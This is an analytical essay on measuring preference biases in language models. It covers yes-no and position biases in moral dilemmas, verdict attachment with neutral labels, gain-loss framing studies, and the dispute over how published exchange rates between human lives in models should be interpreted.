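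A more direct test would mix dilemmas with simple facts in one format. The model would be asked whether it agrees or disagrees that Paris is in France, that Paris is not in France, that the man should rob the store and that he should not. If it answered the factual pairs consistently but leaned by 30 points on the dilemmas, the word "not" would be an unlikely cause. The tester could then replace "should not rob the store" with "should leave the store's money alone". If the lean remained and always favoured the same answer word, that word would be the likely cause. If the lean changed direction with each new wording, the model probably had no settled view of the robbery.

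## Separating the effects of position, word, label and verdict

A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" may disapprove of the action, or it may favour the word "no", the last option, or the negative verdict, whatever word expresses it. Asking "Do you oppose?" as well tests the first explanation, because a model that disapproves should now answer "yes". If it answers "no" again, the other three explanations remain, since "no" is still the word used, the last option and the negative verdict. To separate them, a tester has to change the word, the position and the verdict independently, because repeating the same questions changes none of them.

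### The crossed design

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, separated these effects to find out what caused the bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues had reported in moral dilemmas. The November version, titled *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang ran most of them at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1,353,104 stateless calls, all at temperature 1.

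Nineteen of the 20 dilemmas come word for word from Cheung and colleagues. Each sets an action with better consequences against a moral rule, and the subjects include assisted suicide, a ransom and the killing of a tyrant. Several Claude models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

Huang first measured each model's stance without yes-or-no questions, by having the model separately rate how acceptable the action and its alternative were. Each was rated on two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), in both directions and with three wordings, for a total of 24 rating questions per dilemma. The stance θ is the difference between the two ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. A positive θ means the model favours the action with better consequences, and a θ near zero means it has little or no preference.

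Changing the form of the rating question moved θ by only 0.10 to 0.21 on average, while the dilemmas spread over at least two-thirds of the scale in every configuration. The ratings are therefore a fairly stable reference for comparison with the yes-or-no answers. In the typical configuration, changes of form produced about 90% of the variation in θ for a given dilemma, and random differences between repeats produced the rest. Repeating one form many times would therefore have missed most of the variation.

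For the yes-or-no questions, Huang switched one word between "approve" and "oppose" and varied which answer the prompt listed first. Each of the four combinations appeared in 12 wordings, with up to eight repeats.

### Splitting the bias into word and position

Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours the action when "yes" is the favourable answer, as in "Do you approve?" Let p₋ be the probability that it favours the action when "no" is the favourable answer, as in "Do you oppose?" The two questions are a flip pair, meaning that they differ in a single feature. Huang calculates two numbers from them:

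z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 (stance)

b = p₊ − p₋ (bias)

The stance and the bias both run from −1 to +1. A model that always favours the action has p₊ = p₋ = 1, so its stance is 1 and its bias is 0. A model that always answers "no" has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1. The bias equals the lean towards "yes" in a pair of opposite questions, so a bias of −0.2 is a lean of 20 points towards "no".

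This number still mixes the effect of the word with the effect of its position. If "yes" comes first, a pull towards the last option adds to a pull towards "no". If "no" comes first, the two work against each other:

b with "yes" first = word + position

b with "no" first = word − position

The word term is therefore half the sum of the two biases, and the position term is half their difference. A negative position term means the model is more likely to choose an option when it comes last.

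For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias with "yes" first was −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from position. The share of "yes" answers is (1 + b)/2, so the model answered "yes" to about 5% of the questions. With "no" first, the position effect changed sign, so the bias was about −0.48 (−0.70 + 0.21, with a small difference due to rounding) and the share of "yes" rose to 26%. A consistent model would answer "yes" half the time in both orders. Listing "no" first therefore made Sonnet 4.5 more consistent, but more than half of the bias remained.

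These figures rest on only 43% of the planned comparisons, because each comparison needs a readable answer to all four versions of a question and Huang's software could not read 19% of the model's answers. The software read 98% of the answers to "oppose" questions when "yes" came first, but only 56% when "no" came first. The lean towards "no" is large enough that its direction is hardly in doubt, but its exact size is uncertain.

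The table shows the same split for seven models without reasoning. The last column comes from a separate test with the letters "A" and "B" in place of "yes" and "no".

| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
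| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The large biases towards "no" are all in Claude models, but Claude Sonnet 5 leans slightly towards "yes", so knowing which company made a model isn't enough to correct for its bias.

Position bias can change direction with the answer format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning leaned towards the last option by 0.13 when the answers were "yes" and "no", and towards the first by 0.13 when they were plus and minus signs. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports a similar reversal for GPT-5 mini, which leaned towards the last option by 23 percentage points in yes-or-no questions and 13 points in a forced choice, but towards the first by 16 points when it restated its view in its own words.

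### Using neutral labels to find verdict attachment

In an ordinary question, "yes" always affirms and "no" always denies, so a bias towards the word "no" looks the same as a bias towards denying. Huang separated the two by replacing the words with neutral labels. In some prompts "A" meant yes and "B" meant no, and others reversed this key. Combining two verbs, two keys and two orders gave eight prompts for each dilemma.

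Verdict attachment is the tendency to choose the affirmative verdict, whatever its wording, letter or position. It equals twice the share of affirmative answers across the eight prompts, minus one. A program that always answers "A" or always picks the first option affirms in four of the eight prompts, so it scores zero. A model with a firm view also scores zero, because it affirms one verb and denies the other.

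For Sonnet 4.5, the attachment with letters was +0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, although only 11 dilemmas had enough readable answers. The model's lean towards "no" therefore seems to follow the word rather than the verdict. With letters, the model leaned towards "B" by 0.40 instead.

GPT-5.6-Luna shows the opposite pattern. With letters, its attachment was +0.42, even though its bias in an ordinary flip was only −0.08, small enough that a tester might call the model unbiased. Averaging over both orders would have reduced the apparent bias further, to −0.03. The published components imply that the model affirmed about 57% of the "approve" questions and 85% of the "oppose" questions. These shares total 142%, so on many dilemmas it must have both approved and opposed the same action. The attachment was positive with all five sets of labels that Huang fully tested, at each of three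 reasoning settings.

The attachment may disappear when the answers are "yes" and "no" because a pull of about −0.45 towards the word "no" cancels it. But this doesn't fit well with Luna's results when the answers were "I do" and "I do not", where it leaned towards "I do" by 0.29 in addition to an attachment of 0.20. The key itself might also have an effect, since only the prompts with substitute labels require the model to translate its verdict into another symbol, and that step might favour affirmation. The published results don't show whether either explanation is correct.

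The attachment also depends on the verbs. Huang repeated the test on three configurations, replacing "approve" and "oppose" with whole questions, one about taking the action and the other about taking the alternative, as in the study by Cheung and colleagues. Luna's attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters, from +0.38 to +0.07 with digits, and from +0.39 to +0.13 with plus and minus signs. None of the three lower figures differs clearly from zero. The word term, previously close to zero, became −0.29.

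Random variation probably does not explain these changes. When Huang sent Luna identical prompts again 3 to 14 days later, 14% of the individual answers changed, but the average stance moved by only 0.001. A more likely explanation is that Luna affirmed whichever attitude the question named, since a dilemma gives grounds both to approve and to oppose an action. This is harder to do when the question asks which of two things to do. If this explanation is right, +0.42 measures how Luna responds to "approve" and "oppose" rather than a general readiness to say yes.

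The first version of the study covered fewer models and concluded that verdict attachment was about zero in every leading model it tested. The larger set of models contains three clear exceptions: Luna, GPT-5.4 mini and Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's attachment was +0.26 with letters and +0.25 with digits, but −0.10 with plus and minus signs, so even this measure can change with the labels.

Models also lean towards some of the substitute labels. Opus 5 without reasoning leaned towards "B" by 0.32 but had almost no lean between "1" and "2". Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the minus sign by 0.43. Leans were generally stronger for labels that resemble real answers. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, leaned towards "I do not" by 0.55 but towards "2" by only 0.12. Reversing the key cancels these leans on average, but a tester should still use at least two sets of labels, preferably letters and digits.

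Verdict attachment matters only when an answer affirms or denies something. A choice between a car and $3,000 has no affirmative side, so varying the order and the labels is enough for such pairs. Questions about approval, agreement or permission require all eight prompts and many dilemmas. Luna's result with letters came from 864 calls but only 18 dilemmas, so its 95% interval runs from +0.27 to +0.57. Halving that width would take about 72 dilemmas.

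### Why a small bias may only mean easy questions

A model's average bias depends on which dilemmas the tester chose. If the model strongly favours one side, a pull towards "no" rarely changes its answer. Huang found that bias was largest for dilemmas near a tie and almost vanished where the ratings were one-sided. A simple formula describes this pattern:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The susceptibility m is how far the answer format shifts the model's stance, in units of θ, and a positive m is a shift towards "yes". The decisiveness parameter s sets how sharply the answers change as θ passes zero, and a smaller s means a more decisive model. The formula matches the log-odds correction for order swaps, with θ/s as the preference and m/s as the bias. Because θ comes from the ratings, Huang can estimate m and s separately.

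The table gives four invented cases, all with a susceptibility of 0.4.

| s | θ | p₊ | p₋ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 (near a tie) | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 (one-sided) | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 (near a tie) | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 (one-sided) | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.18 |

In the first two rows, the same model has a bias of 0.74 on one dilemma and 0.07 on another. A tester who used only dilemmas like the second would conclude that the format hardly mattered. The last two rows show a less decisive model, whose bias is smaller near the tie but extends to dilemmas where it has a clear preference.

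Three configurations with almost no average bias illustrate the problem. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a susceptibility to the words "yes" and "no" could easily have shown up. The estimate was −0.03 (interval −0.12 to +0.09). Huang calls this configuration genuinely robust, but that can apply only to the ordinary yes-or-no format, because it had verdict attachments of 0.22 to 0.31 with letters, digits and signs.

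Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three dilemmas, because it strongly favoured most of the actions that other models rejected. The fitted formula suggests two sizeable pulls in opposite directions, towards "no" and towards the first option, but it is based on very little data. Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the results are weak evidence of how it would behave at an exact tie.

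Decisiveness (s) describes how the model's probabilities depend on its own ratings. It is distinct from temperature, though both affect how evenly answers split. Every call used temperature 1, and s still ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

Huang also tested whether the formula could predict results on ten new dilemmas. Before reading any of the yes-or-no answers, Huang used the old estimates for Haiku 4.5 to predict the model's average biases.

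| Term | Average on the old dilemmas | Prediction for the new ones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Position | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The formula predicted the word term better than the old average did, but the position term worse. It predicted bias on individual dilemmas poorly, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39 between predicted and observed bias. Haiku was also close to evenly split on all ten new dilemmas, so the test could not check the formula's most useful prediction, that bias shrinks on one-sided questions. For now, the formula is better for diagnosing a suspiciously small average than for correcting single answers.

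### What reasoning changed

Reasoning greatly reduced the largest biases. With "yes" first, Sonnet 4.5's bias went from −0.91 to −0.22 and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. Haiku 4.5's went from −0.74 to −0.42, which is still large.

In Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting nearly removed the position term, which went from −0.13 to −0.02, but left the word term at about −0.15. Reasoning may not account for all of this improvement. Huang tested the highest setting about two weeks after the others, and a related measure of position bias in the same model, with reasoning off, fell from 0.18 to 0.09 between June and August. The model's name had not changed, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the weights behind a model name stay fixed, though the software around them may change. The model's measured lean towards "no" was −0.273 both times.

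Haiku 4.5's fitted values suggest a similar difference between word and position. At an exact tie, the bias depends only on the ratio m/s. For position, reasoning cut this ratio from 0.91 to 0.44, which lowers the bias from 0.43 to 0.22. For the word "no", susceptibility (m) fell by 59%, but s fell by 63%, so the ratio rose from 1.11 to 1.21. Reasoning seems to have narrowed the range of dilemmas on which the word mattered without weakening its effect at a tie. The 1.21 is a rough estimate, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.93 to 1.85.

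As GPT-5.6-Luna's reasoning setting went from none to low to high, its verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22. A simple flip would have missed this improvement, because the model's ordinary bias barely changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09). In GPT-5.4 mini, ordinary bias rose from +0.01 with no reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting, then fell to +0.11 at the high one.

The name of a reasoning setting also doesn't reliably indicate how much a model reasoned. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of its calls, Sonnet 5 in 99.1% and Luna in 60.5%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, the model typically used seven of them. Testers comparing "reasoning" with "no reasoning" should therefore count the reasoning tokens used, since the two conditions may be almost identical.

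### Free answers and a second model to read them

If the answer format causes the bias, a tester can remove the format. Huang asked models what they would do and told them to name one course of action in their own words, without "yes", "no" or a letter. Two other models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then read each reply separately and recorded which course the model had chosen, if either.

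Both readers found a clear choice in 22,471 of 23,035 replies (97.5%), and they never named opposite courses in those replies. They gave the same classification to 99.3% of the replies that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had made a choice.

The readers might have had format biases too, so Huang tested them the same way as the original models. Neither swapping the order of the two courses in the reader's instructions nor using neutral labels reversed any choice in either model. Huang also classified 120 of the hardest replies without seeing the readers' answers. Where both Huang and a reader found a choice, they agreed on its direction in all 91 cases for the Anthropic reader and in 82 of 83 for the OpenAI reader. Overall agreement, which also counts whether a reply contained a choice at all, was lower, at 88% for the Anthropic reader and 78% for the OpenAI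 reader.

The high rate of clear choices is partly due to the instructions, which required the model to decide. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used a similar method for everyday situations in which a user asks for advice. Without an instruction to commit to one recommendation, most models frequently replied that both options were possible. Even with the instruction, the model used to interpret the replies could not identify a choice in 4% of them. The researchers collected 20 replies per situation, so they could drop the unclear ones and still have at least ten in 99% of cases. In a study of preferences, however, the unclear replies are part of the result, because they may come from questions on which the model has no preference.

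In Huang's study, the correlation across dilemmas between the free-text choices and θ had a median of 0.87 over 21 configurations and was never below 0.77. The correlation between the free-text choices and the yes-or-no stance z, averaged over verbs and orders, had the same median. The models therefore ranked the dilemmas similarly by rating, free choice and balanced yes-or-no answers, even when their raw yes-or-no answers were badly biased. This supports the view that format effects distort a fairly stable stance, at least for these dilemmas. A high correlation doesn't show that the methods agree on close cases, where a model could favour acting under one method and not acting under another. The free-text results also leave out Haiku 4.5, one of the two models with the largest biases.

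### Familiar dilemmas and older models

Moral dilemmas are a favourable setting for finding a stable stance. These dilemmas come from published research, so the models may have been trained on them or on discussions of them. A model might rate a lifeboat dilemma consistently because it has learned what people usually say about it, and be less consistent about an unfamiliar policy or a choice between two jobs. Huang also varied only the question and the answers, keeping the text of each dilemma fixed, so the results don't show whether a reworded dilemma would produce the same stance.

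Eighteen dilemmas are few for the number of comparisons. In a simulation based on the study's own data, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time on average. The larger estimates, such as Sonnet 4.5's word term, are big enough that this doesn't matter, but a bias of 0.03 whose interval barely excludes zero is weak evidence of a real bias.

The formulas also treat "approve" and "oppose" as exact opposites, so if a neutral model answers "no" to both, the word term counts that as bias. Two results suggest that neutrality is not the main cause of the lean towards "no". First, the models nearly always chose a course when they answered freely. Second, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were both near a tie on almost every dilemma, yet only Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards "no".

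Huang collected the data between June and August 2026 and tested neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor any version of GPT-6. Many of the largest biases appeared with reasoning off, a setting that GPT-6 Astra does not offer. Anyone testing a newer model should expect a different mix of biases and repeat the crossed test, starting with questions where the model's ratings are nearly tied.

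## Rewording the outcomes

Swapping or relabelling two options doesn't change their descriptions. If a tester rewords the descriptions and the model's answer changes, the change is a framing effect only if both wordings describe the same outcomes, so the tester has to check that they do.

### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) reports the best-known framing effect. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. The first programme would save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most participants (72%) chose the first.

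Another group read about the same programmes with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the first programme, 50 percentage points lower than in the other group.

Both programmes leave 200 people alive on average, so either choice is defensible, but the choice should not depend on whether the outcomes are given as survivors or deaths. The usual explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the wording changes that point. They tend to choose the sure option when the outcomes seem like gains and to gamble when they seem like losses.

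Even this pair of wordings may not match exactly. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. If a reader assumes that 50 of them recover anyway, the sure programme leaves 250 people alive and is better than the gamble. "400 people will die" rules out that assumption. A reader who prefers whichever programme saves more lives could therefore choose differently in the two versions without being inconsistent.

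### Six models under gain and loss wording

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) adapts the problem to four topics: a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each puts 600 units at risk, such as people or hectares of forest. The sure option keeps a third of them, and the gamble keeps all or none. Each topic was worded both as gains and as losses, and the sure option was randomly labelled "A" or "B". The table shows how often each model chose the sure option, with 120 calls per wording.

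| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 points |

All six models shifted in the same direction as people do, but the size of the shift depended on the exact wording. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the four original scenarios twice without changing the numbers or the frame, the shift varied between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

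In other conditions, the models could first open two, three or four of seven information cards about the options. One card described the worst case. In the outbreak scenario, a model that opened this card learned that the sure programme leaves 400 people unsaved, whichever wording it had read. If the models had assumed that some of the 400 would recover, the card should have corrected that assumption.

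When GPT-4o-mini could open four cards, it opened the worst-case card in 95% of its calls, but its gap was still 66 points. Missing information about the 400 therefore can't explain most of this model's framing effect. GPT-4.1's gap fell to 4 points with four cards, but this is weak evidence that the model understood the outcomes better, because most of the cards also gave new reasons to avoid the gamble, such as delays and side effects. GPT-4.1 already chose the sure option every time under gain wording, so these reasons could only make it choose that option more often under loss wording, which would narrow the gap.

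With cards, most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths. GPT-4.1 chose the sure programme in 66 of 90 such calls and GPT-4o in 59, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. The models may have recognised the famous problem from their training data or reacted to the mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test either explanation.

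They also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. When students opened at most one card before deciding, they chose the sure option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% of the time in the loss scenarios. This 19-point difference (before rounding) does not isolate the effect of framing, because the students always saw the gain scenarios first and each topic appeared in only one wording. When students opened more cards, there was no clear difference, but they chose how many to open.

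All six models answered without reasoning. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in which conversational models were sensitive to whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses, and reasoning models mostly were not.

Averaging works less well for wording than for order. Two options have only two orders, so a tester can balance them completely, but a description has any number of paraphrases, and the average depends on which ones the tester writes. GPT-4.1's average of 69% for the sure option is specific to this mixture of wordings, and a mixture with more loss wordings would have given a lower figure.

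### When the model can answer "uncertain"

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a framing effect that looks very different. They wrote 240 scenarios in which a user asks for advice about a treatment, an investment, a career move or a legal step. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version a 40% chance that it won't. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

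The answer changed category in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but it went from "yes" to "no" or back in only 0.63%. Nearly all the changes (98.1%) involved "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording (1,301 cases), followed by "yes" to "uncertain" (681). Together these make up 94% of the changes involving "uncertain", so the loss wording pushed the advice consistently towards "no".

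The effect was also larger than the random variation between calls. In a follow-up with three models, repeated answers to the same wording differed 7% of the time, while answers to the two wordings differed 34% of the time.

The third answer, "uncertain", helps explain why reversals were so rare. Suppose a model has a score for each action and answers "yes" above an upper threshold, "no" below a lower one and "uncertain" in between. If loss wording lowers the score by d and the thresholds are a distance w apart, the answer can go from "yes" to "no" only if d is larger than w. A wide enough "uncertain" band would therefore prevent all reversals, even if many answers changed category.

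A forced choice has only one threshold, so any fall in score that crosses it reverses the answer. If the scores are spread evenly, a given fall is half as likely to cross that threshold as to cross one of the two that exist when "uncertain" is allowed. On this assumption, Zhang and colleagues would have found reversals in about one comparison in six without the "uncertain" option, compared with the 0.63% they observed.

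That is still well below the gaps of 27 to 79 points in the disease-style scenarios. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. Its advice changed category in 63% of comparisons and reversed in 2%. By the same reasoning, it would reverse in about a third of cases under a forced choice, compared with its 60-point gap in the other study. The rest of the difference may come from the questions. Chandramouli and Gernand's options had equal or similar expected outcomes, so a small effect of wording could decide the answer. Many of the advice questions were probably less close, with chances of success from 20% to 80%. A tester could measure the effect of the third answer directly by giving the same model the same scenarios with and without it.

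Reasoning models were not immune here. GPT-5's advice changed category in 33% of comparisons, more often than that of GPT-4.1-mini (29%).

Zhang and colleagues report that stating both probabilities reduced category changes from 34% to 6.7%. But this made the gain and loss versions identical, with the chance of success first and the chance of failure second. Answers to identical prompts can differ only by chance, and 6.7% is close to the 7% that repeated calls produced. The result gives developers a good reason to standardise how they present probabilities, but it doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to framing. To show that, the tester would have to state both probabilities in both versions and reverse their order in one. When the models were told to work out both probabilities themselves, the two versions still differed, and category changes fell only to 23%.

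The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but they may give the model different information about the user. Someone who mentions a 40% chance of failure may be more worried than someone who mentions a 60% chance of success, and a good adviser might take that into account. A tester can weaken this explanation for a changed preference by attributing the figure to a neutral source, such as a published study, in both versions.

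### Are the two voting prompts equivalent?

The largest of the three studies, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), gave 82 models two versions of a vote in which every living person must choose A or B. The models chose B in 4.3% of calls with the first version and 68.8% with the second. Wang and Zhang describe the versions as logically equivalent, but each leaves different facts for the reader to infer.

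| Fact | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who chooses A survives | Stated | Inferred |
| Those who choose B die if most people choose A | Stated | Stated |
| Everyone survives if most people choose B | Inferred | Stated |
| What happens if exactly half choose B | Inferred | Missing |

Wang and Zhang include a table in which the outcomes of the two versions match, but they had to fill in the unstated outcomes themselves. The tie hardly matters in a vote of billions, but the top row matters a great deal because the guarantee that A is safe is the best argument for choosing it. The second version states that everyone survives if B wins, but leaves the model to infer that nobody who chooses A can die.

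The results with and without visible reasoning fit this explanation. The share of calls choosing B rose from 5% in the first version to 81% in the second without visible reasoning, and from 0.3% to 25% with it. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to identify A as always safe. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups of calls may contain different models.

The vote has another weakness as a test of preferences, which would remain even if both versions stated every outcome. Whether B is dangerous depends on what other people choose, and they presumably read the same text. A model may predict that most people will choose A after a prompt that stresses that A is safe, and B after one that stresses that everyone can survive. If it prefers to save as many people as possible without dying for nothing, it could sensibly choose A in the first case and B in the second. Its prediction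 about other people would have changed, but its preferences would not.

Changing the wording clearly had a large effect on most models. The share choosing B rose from 0% to 100% for the three Mistral models, but only from 25% to 35% for the three DeepSeek models. It is much less clear whether the effect was an inconsistency. To find out, a tester could add the missing facts to both versions, state how many other people have already chosen each option, and see how much of the difference remains.

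### The price of a life in GPT-4o

The same question about equivalence lies behind the dispute over the most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering*, the exchange rates between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues gave models outcomes such as "600 people who identify as Christian are saved from terminal illness", varying the group and the number. They fitted utilities to the choices as they had for their main list of outcomes, and then fitted a curve for each group X:

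U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Here N is the number of people saved, a_X measures how strongly the utility responds to that number, and b_X is the utility of saving one person. An exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers at which two groups have equal utility. If the groups share the same slope a, then

number of Y per X = exp((b_X − b_Y) / a).

The exponential can turn a small preference into a large exchange rate. If saving one person from group X has a utility 0.5 higher than saving one person from group Y, the rate is 1.6 when the slope a is 1, but 7.4 when a is 0.25. A model that hardly distinguishes between 100 lives and 200 will therefore appear to value groups very unequally, even if its preference between the groups is weak. A study that publishes exchange rates should publish the slopes too.

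One of the published exchange rates for GPT-4o is roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. An outside tester reran the experiment with the original prompts and then with a version that stated what would be lost. For example, one original prompt compared saving 600 Christians with saving 500 Muslims. The new version added that the 500 Muslims would die in the first case and the 600 Christians in the second.

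| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |

Every rate moved towards 1, and the tester was unsure whether 1.4 differed from 1 by more than noise. With the original wording, the rerun had already produced lower figures than the published ones, so the fair comparison is between the two columns rather than with the published figures.

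If GPT-4o had simply valued some lives more than others, stating the deaths should have left the rates about the same. The new version mentions each group twice, once as survivors and once as victims. That might make the choices more decisive, but the group and the number of people would both count twice, so their ratio would not change. GPT-4o seems to have interpreted the two versions as different questions.

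An explanation from GPT-4o-mini suggests what the difference might be. When it chose $30 for itself over saving a life, it described the money as a tangible benefit and said the rescue lacked context. Its explanation didn't acknowledge that taking the money meant the person would die. The outside tester concluded that the model was choosing which of two pieces of news it would rather hear. When the prompt stated that the person would otherwise die, the model chose to save them more than 99.9% of the time in both orders.

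### The dispute over what the prompts measure

Mazeika replied that the prompts were meant to compare news. They ask which state of the world the model would prefer, given what each option implies about it, and the two options can both be true. Adding the deaths to an option therefore changes the state of the world it describes, so he would not expect exactly the same utilities. He also reported that the rates changed little when the prompt specified that the people "would otherwise die".

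The outside tester answered that a model can prefer one piece of news to another without valuing one person's life more. Suppose a model prefers to hear that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria than that someone in the United States has. Malaria is common in Nigeria but rare in the United States, so the American news also suggests that there may be an outbreak. The model could value both people equally and still prefer the Nigerian news.

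Mazeika objected that terminal illness exists everywhere, so hearing about it does not suggest anything unusual. This is reasonable for the comparison between countries. The news interpretation is even harder to apply to religion, because it isn't obvious why the rescue of a dying Christian would imply worse things about the world than the rescue of a dying atheist.

He also argued that the phrase "would otherwise die" already makes it clear that only one group survives. The outside tester pointed out that the released code appeared to draw the published graph from prompts without that phrase. If the choice was already clear, it is also hard to explain why stating it explicitly reduced the rates so much.

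Under either interpretation, the published rates do not show how many people GPT-4o would let die to save someone else. Either the two wordings mean the same thing and GPT-4o's exchange rate is unstable, or they mean different things and the original wording does not measure that trade. A prompt could distinguish these possibilities by specifying that 1,000 people in each country have the same illness, a hospital has enough medicine for one group, and everyone in the other group will die. If the rates remained far from 1, they would be much better evidence that GPT-4o values people in different countries unequally.

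Mazeika agreed that GPT-4o does not have a single utility function for all situations. He said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, and compared the two sets of values to fast and slow thinking in people. An auditor would therefore need to test a model with the reasoning setting its users will have.

### Exchange rates in newer models

Newer models also show large differences between groups when tested with similar methods. The blogger Arctotherium (2025) compared political affiliations in *new data reveals political bias*, following an October 2025 rerun of the exchange-rate experiment with categories such as race, sex and immigration status. In the rerun, GPT-5 valued all racial groups almost equally except white people, whose lives counted for a twentieth as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white lives at an eighth of Black lives and an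 eighteenth of South Asian ones. Grok 4 Fast valued the groups almost equally.

These results show that the pattern also occurs in models other than GPT-4o. They do not settle the dispute about what the pattern means, because asking new models a similar question cannot show how those models understand the question.

The October list does contain an accidental test of rewording, because it includes both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two names for largely the same people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of all the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" next to last. The published rates imply that it valued an "undocumented immigrant" between 40 and 70 times as much as an "illegal alien". For GPT-5, the ratio was about 11.

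Few people would defend valuing the same life differently under two names, so the models more likely responded to the attitude each term conveys. "Illegal alien" is common in hostile writing about immigration, and a model may have learned to associate the phrase with less sympathetic outcomes. If so, other rates on the list may also partly measure how favourable a label sounds. A tester could check this by giving every group two or three names and reporting how far the rates between names for the same group differ from 1.

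*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) changed the surrounding task but kept the descriptions of the outcomes the same. Five models faced the same choices with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

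These factors can't be compared directly with the change from 5.9 to 1.4, because this study defines an exchange rate as one outcome's utility divided by another's, with "no change" set to zero, and that ratio can become very large when the second outcome is almost neutral. Comparing the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates also exaggerates the spread. The average difference between two contexts was smaller, at a factor of 1.55. Still, the effect of context is probably not just noise. In a separate experiment on country preferences with Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for changes in temperature.

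### Checking that two wordings ask the same thing

The tester can do the first check without running a model. They list what happens to everyone under each option in every possible case, using only what the text states, and then compare the lists for the two wordings. If a reader has to infer an entry in one version but not in the other, that difference could explain a different answer.

| Pair of wordings | What differs besides the frame |
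|---|---|
| 200 saved or 400 dead | The fate of the other 400 in the gain version |
| 60% success or 40% failure | Possibly the user's attitude |
| The two voting prompts | Whether the text guarantees that A is safe, and what others may choose |
| Lives saved, with or without the deaths | Whether the other group dies |
| "Undocumented immigrants" or "illegal aliens" | The attitude that the term conveys |

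Some pairs of questions are meant to fail this check. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, which ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, uses up to four questions for each comparison. One is which of two people the model trusts more to do the right thing, and another is which it would work for. Someone could trust a judge more than an inventor and still prefer to work for the inventor. A model whose rankings differ between these questions has not contradicted itself, and averaging the rankings gives a general measure of favour rather than a more accurate measure of trust.

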